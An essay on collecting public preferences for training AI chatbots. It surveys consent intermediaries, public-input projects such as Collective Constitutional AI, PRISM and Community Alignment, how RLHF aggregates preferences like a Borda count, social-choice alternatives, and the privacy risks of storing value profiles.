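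Suppose a company asks whether it may train on conversations with its health chatbot, and four people refuse. Meera asked about a miscarriage and wants to keep it private. Tom distrusts the company. Lucia was in a hurry and pressed the nearest button. David objects in principle to machines giving medical advice. All four have the same consent record, so the records can't help the company decide whether its chatbot should suggest a likely diagnosis or send users to a doctor. Meera and Tom might want the diagnosis, Lucia might want the referral, and David would rather the chatbot didn't answer at all.

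A developer that treated permissions as votes would mostly measure how people feel about AI companies. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI and used it more often were more willing to share data with it. Among the participants whose choices varied most, the variation was linked to trust in AI, concern about privacy and familiarity with the technology.

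The word "preference" adds to the confusion, because it can also refer to conditions on the use of data. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used copyright licences, is developing "preference signals" that let creators state their terms for the use of their work in AI training. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* describes how these could work with a draft internet standard. A creator could use a machine-readable tag to refuse training unless the developer gives credit, supports the creator financially or releases its model openly. These conditional permissions show what a creator wants in return for the data, which is more than a yes or no, but they don't show how the creator thinks the trained model should answer people.

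*Measuring relative AI alignment in terms of data pipelines* proposes calling a system more aligned with a group if the group's members know how their data reaches the system, can work out how changing that flow would affect it, and have the power to change it. That power would help a group bargain. But patients could control every record that goes into a medical chatbot and still dislike how it talks to them, so control over data is better seen as a way to get an aligned system than as the definition of one.

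Collecting preferences requires permission because a rating linked to a person is personal data and may reveal their religion or politics. A consent manager could record that someone has agreed to share their ratings, but somebody would still have to ask them for the ratings.

### Projects that asked the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the first large experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them for rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, the voting tool that the British choirs later used to discuss their dataset. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements.

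The researchers didn't simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement needed about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agreed, the score would be:

0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

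That statement would fail, even though about three-quarters of all voters supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair given this safeguard. But the safeguard only protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. It would not protect a few dozen disabled participants scattered across both groups. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the process more broadly for offering no formal guarantees about whose views count.

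Huang and colleagues then reworded the winning statements as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. They also differed in tone. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, so the bias scores are only indirect evidence that the public's model reflects what the public asked for.

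PRISM, also from 2024, collected ratings instead of rules. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants, including samples matched to the British and American populations. They first described their values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data for experiments on personalised models, participants then talked to chatbots and rated up to four answers at a time on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A pseudonymous code links each rating to the person's profile, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom. The project produced a dataset for others to train on but did not itself change a model.

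Researchers at Meta found that people can't express different values in data like this if every answer on offer reflects similar ones. For example, someone grieving might want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if all four answers are secular. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The models leaned towards secular values and self-expression and away from tradition and security.

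When the researchers told one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 per cent include the annotator's explanation of their choice.

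To measure the effect on models, Zhang and colleagues trained several towards particular values, using either ordinary or deliberately varied answers to PRISM's prompts. With ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance. With varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But an AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The test therefore shows that models can learn a wider range of values from varied answers, but not that the annotators would prefer the new models.

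OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's own rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the rules match public opinion, because the model had itself learned from human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

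OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, some drafted by a researcher and others by a model. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and it didn't publish any measurement of how the changes affected its models.

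The newest work tries to satisfy individuals instead of finding rules for everyone. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a 57-question survey of 959 Americans to measure how important 19 values, such as security, achievement and caring for others, are to each person. When someone asks for advice, the system identifies which values the question involves, selects the two that matter most to that person and tells the model to emphasise them. The strongest version also adds small sets of extra model weights, each trained for one value.

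They tested the system on 152 of the profiles, chosen to be as different as possible. The table shows how closely the order of values in the model's advice matched the order in the person's profile, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| What the model received | Match with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
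| The most relevant values only | 0.372 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra weights | 0.522 |

Demographic details hardly helped, which suggests that the records intermediaries already handle may be a poor guide to people's values. An AI rater produced these scores, and human raters saw a smaller effect. When 51 participants read answers from the version that used only the relevant values, they rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. The model was also worse at reflecting the priorities of people who care most about power and status, probably because earlier training had made it cautious and considerate.

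### What an intermediary could add

These projects mostly recruited strangers through survey or data-labelling companies, asked them once and lost touch. An intermediary could improve on this in several ways.

A consent intermediary could check that participants are real and distinct. Anyone paid to answer surveys has a reason to open two accounts or let a chatbot answer. Account aggregators already verify people's mobile numbers, and an intermediary could confirm to a developer that each response came from a different member without identifying anyone. The check would be imperfect, because some people have two numbers and some families share a phone, but it would still make large-scale fraud more expensive.

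OpenAI could have shown its participants the proposed rules and asked whether the rules matched what they meant. An intermediary could ask the same members that question a month later, and again after the developer had trained the model.

Lasting contact matters because people change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose values develop over time while AI assistants learn from its past preferences. The more strongly the assistants held people to those preferences, the worse off the population became, though rapid updates could offset some of the harm. This result comes from a model rather than real users, but it suggests that stored preferences should expire, as an account aggregator's consent records do.

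A person could reuse one set of preferences with many developers instead of answering each one's questions, which would reduce consent fatigue. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) warns that a portable profile may reproduce the imbalance between people and platforms unless people can revoke it, choose which parts to disclose and limit how it is used. How well revocation works depends on how the developer uses the preferences. If a chatbot reads someone's profile each time it answers, withdrawing the profile takes effect from the next answer. If the developer has trained a model on that person's ratings, removing their influence is as difficult as removing the influence of any other training data.

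Large developers could easily afford to pay people for their time. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At the lower rate, an intermediary would need $280,000 to pay 10,000 members for an hour each.

Trustees could make a developer explain why it rejected a rule that members supported, which no survey does, and withhold next year's ratings if the explanation was poor. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared dataset of human preferences. Chan and colleagues went further and proposed that their public data trust should control human feedback as well as web text. Crowdwork platforms would let each worker choose whether to place their ratings in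 the trust, and workers would have a reason to do so because it would strengthen their bargaining position.

Bargaining together may be legally risky, since antitrust law can treat independent sellers who agree on terms as a cartel. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) calls on regulators to publish guidance that bargaining groups don't break antitrust law, and on AI safety advocates to fund and support these groups.

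India's intermediaries are poorly placed to collect people's values. Account aggregators aren't allowed to run any other business. Consent managers can't read the data they carry, so they could deliver someone's encrypted ratings to a developer but couldn't analyse people's views or argue for them, as a data trust or cooperative could.

A small project, the Public AI Data Flywheel, comes closest to a working combination of consent and values collection. *The OpenWebUI Action MVP* describes a button in a public chatbot that lets users donate a conversation to an open dataset. Users can add feedback on the answers, and they choose a licence, a machine-readable rule on AI training and the name under which the chat appears. The permission and feedback are stored in one record, which reviewers can discuss in public before accepting it. The default rule prohibits training unless the developer gives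 credit.

The project's user guide, *Public AI Data Flywheel*, acknowledges that no technical barrier enforces the training rule, and that although the project will remove a chat from its own dataset on request, it can't recall copies that others have made. There are no published figures on how many people have contributed or whether any model has changed as a result. The project also has no trustee who bargains for contributors. No trial appears to have had an intermediary that represents its members, collects their preferences and also gets a developer to train on them.

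### Who would take part

People who volunteer their values may differ from those who don't. Suppose a health chatbot has 100,000 users, and an intermediary asks whether it should suggest likely diagnoses. Only 10 per cent reply, and 70 per cent of those say yes. Among the 90,000 who ignore the question, only 40 per cent would have said yes. True support is therefore:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%

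A developer that followed the replies would give most users something they don't want.

Pollsters correct for this by reweighting. Suppose half of all users are under 40, but 80 per cent of those who reply are. Of the younger respondents 75 per cent say yes, and of the older ones 50 per cent. If the intermediary counts each older person four times as heavily as each younger one, the two age groups have equal influence:

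| Estimate | Share who want diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Replies as received | 70% |
| Replies reweighted by age | 62.5% |
| All users | 43% |

Reweighting by age removes less than a third of the error. It would have removed all of it if people who replied had the same views as others their age. Here they don't, perhaps because people of any age who like AI are keener to answer questions about it. The intermediary could reweight by enthusiasm for AI only if it knew how enthusiastic the 90 per cent who didn't reply were.

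The real projects have gaps of this kind. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people gave unusable answers in the pilot. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Having many participants does not fix these gaps, as the Canadian stroke registry showed for medical records.

An intermediary could do better by choosing members at random, paying them and following up with those who don't reply. If it persuaded even 500 of the non-responders to answer, it could estimate how much they differ from those who replied at first. But its members would still be a self-selected group. Fewer than 2 per cent of Californian internet users have joined the state's free deletion platform, and a cooperative with similar uptake would represent people who care unusually strongly about data. A random sample of the public would be a better guide to how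 a chatbot should treat everyone than the membership of any existing intermediary.

### How training adds up people's preferences

Even a perfect sample contains people who disagree, and the reward model has to turn their comparisons into one score for each answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference training does this in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

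This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until the win rate that the formula predicts for it, averaged over its rivals, equals its average win rate in the data. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answers end up in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models are more constrained and can do worse. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another, but the reward model ranks it lower.

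Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off, and the chatbot can talk about grants, essays or campus visits. The first two columns of numbers below give invented values for how much each group benefits:

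| Answer | Benefit to the well-off 80% | Benefit to the low-income 20% | Average benefit | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 7 | 100 | 25.6 | 20% |
| Essays | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 40% |

The grant answer does the most good on average, but it ranks last. Only the low-income fifth of students prefer it to the essay answer or the campus-visit answer, so its average win rate is 20 per cent. The essay answer averages 90 per cent, because everyone prefers it to the visit answer and 80 per cent prefer it to the grant answer. Training would therefore teach the chatbot to talk about essays. A comparison records that a student prefers the grant answer, but not that she may be unable to afford college without it.

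The Borda count is also democratic in that it favors answers most people find acceptable over those that divide them, which may be what a company wants from a chatbot with a billion users. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But developers seldom choose the rule deliberately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that RLHF settles disagreements between raters only implicitly.

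Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer wins. Now add a slightly worse version of the long answer. The short answer still gets 60 per cent against each long one, so its average is 60 per cent. The original long answer gets 40 per cent against the short one and 100 per cent against its inferior copy, so it wins with an average of 70 per cent. Language models produce many near-copies, so this could easily happen by accident.

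Strategic raters could exploit the same weakness. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 49 rank them Y, X, Z. X wins narrowly, with an average of 75.5 per cent against 74.5 for Y. If three of the 49 pretend to think X is the worst, its average drops to 74 and Y wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. An intermediary might make it worse. Verifying identities prevents people from voting twice but not from exaggerating, and a trustee with a duty to put members first could see which false rankings would help them. A developer that accepted ratings from a trust would be wise to draw the raters at random and keep the trustees from coaching them.

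### What social choice researchers propose

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it to decide who gives feedback, what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

Near-copies are the easiest to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to an answer when many others resemble it, so adding another version of the long answer would barely affect the scores. Someone must still decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

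Another proposal, Nash learning, drops the single score and trains the chatbot to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. This helps when group preferences run in a circle. If a third of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X and the rest Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each answer loses to another by majority vote, so Nash learning would use each a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) connects this method to an established voting rule called maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues report that, when people choose consistently, the worst-case loss of average benefit is at least about twice as large with standard training as with Nash learning.

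Nash learning wouldn't help the low-income students, though. Essays beat each of the other two answers in a head-to-head vote, so the chatbot would talk about essays every time. Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* proposes a scheme in which people assess every possible answer to a prompt, a consensus-seeking voting tool turns their assessments into a group decision, and the developer trains on the decisions. That chatbot would also talk about essays every time unless the group looked for a compromise. Well-off voters might agree to a line about grants in every answer if somebody explained what it would mean to other students.

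To protect a strongly affected minority, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, is enough to tell them apart. The time someone takes to decide also gives some information about this. A developer who knows how strongly people feel could maximise average benefit or choose a rule that favours equality, such as multiplying people's benefits together. If one answer gives two people 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the totals are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so the multiplication rule selects the more equal answer.

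The best technical argument for an intermediary is that it could link a person's answers under a code without revealing their name. Methods that use several answers from one person require this link. But once people know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest fix, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer. A wide range for the grant answer would show the developer that raters disagree about it. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The figure was 13.4 per cent for a model that scored answers by the bottom of their range, and this model was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. This approach suits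 safety better than it suits the students' case, because a cautious developer might avoid the grant answer simply because raters disagree about it.

### The risks of storing people's values

Personalisation could avoid much of the conflict. If the chatbot could identify students with little money, it could tell them about grants and discuss essays with everyone else. But that requires a profile of each person, and a list of someone's deepest priorities is more sensitive than most records that intermediaries handle today.

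Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to people's values is probably also more persuasive. A political campaign with profiles of voters' values could present the same policy as a matter of security to one voter and of fairness to another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider informed, revocable consent a precondition for using such profiles, however a company obtains them, and suggest telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values. Developers could also infer values from ordinary conversations, so people who refuse to fill in a questionnaire may end up with a profile anyway.

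An intermediary that kept millions of value profiles would attract thieves and, if it went bankrupt, buyers. A clean room could reduce the danger for research on groups by releasing average views with differential privacy and keeping individual answers sealed. It is less useful for personal advice, because the chatbot has to know something about the person it is talking to.

A chatbot may not need a person's full values profile. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, the model did better with a few relevant values than with all 19. Software on the user's own phone could keep the full profile, work out which values a question involves and send only those to the chatbot. The developer could still assemble the profile from many questions, unless its contract with the intermediary required it to delete the values after each answer.
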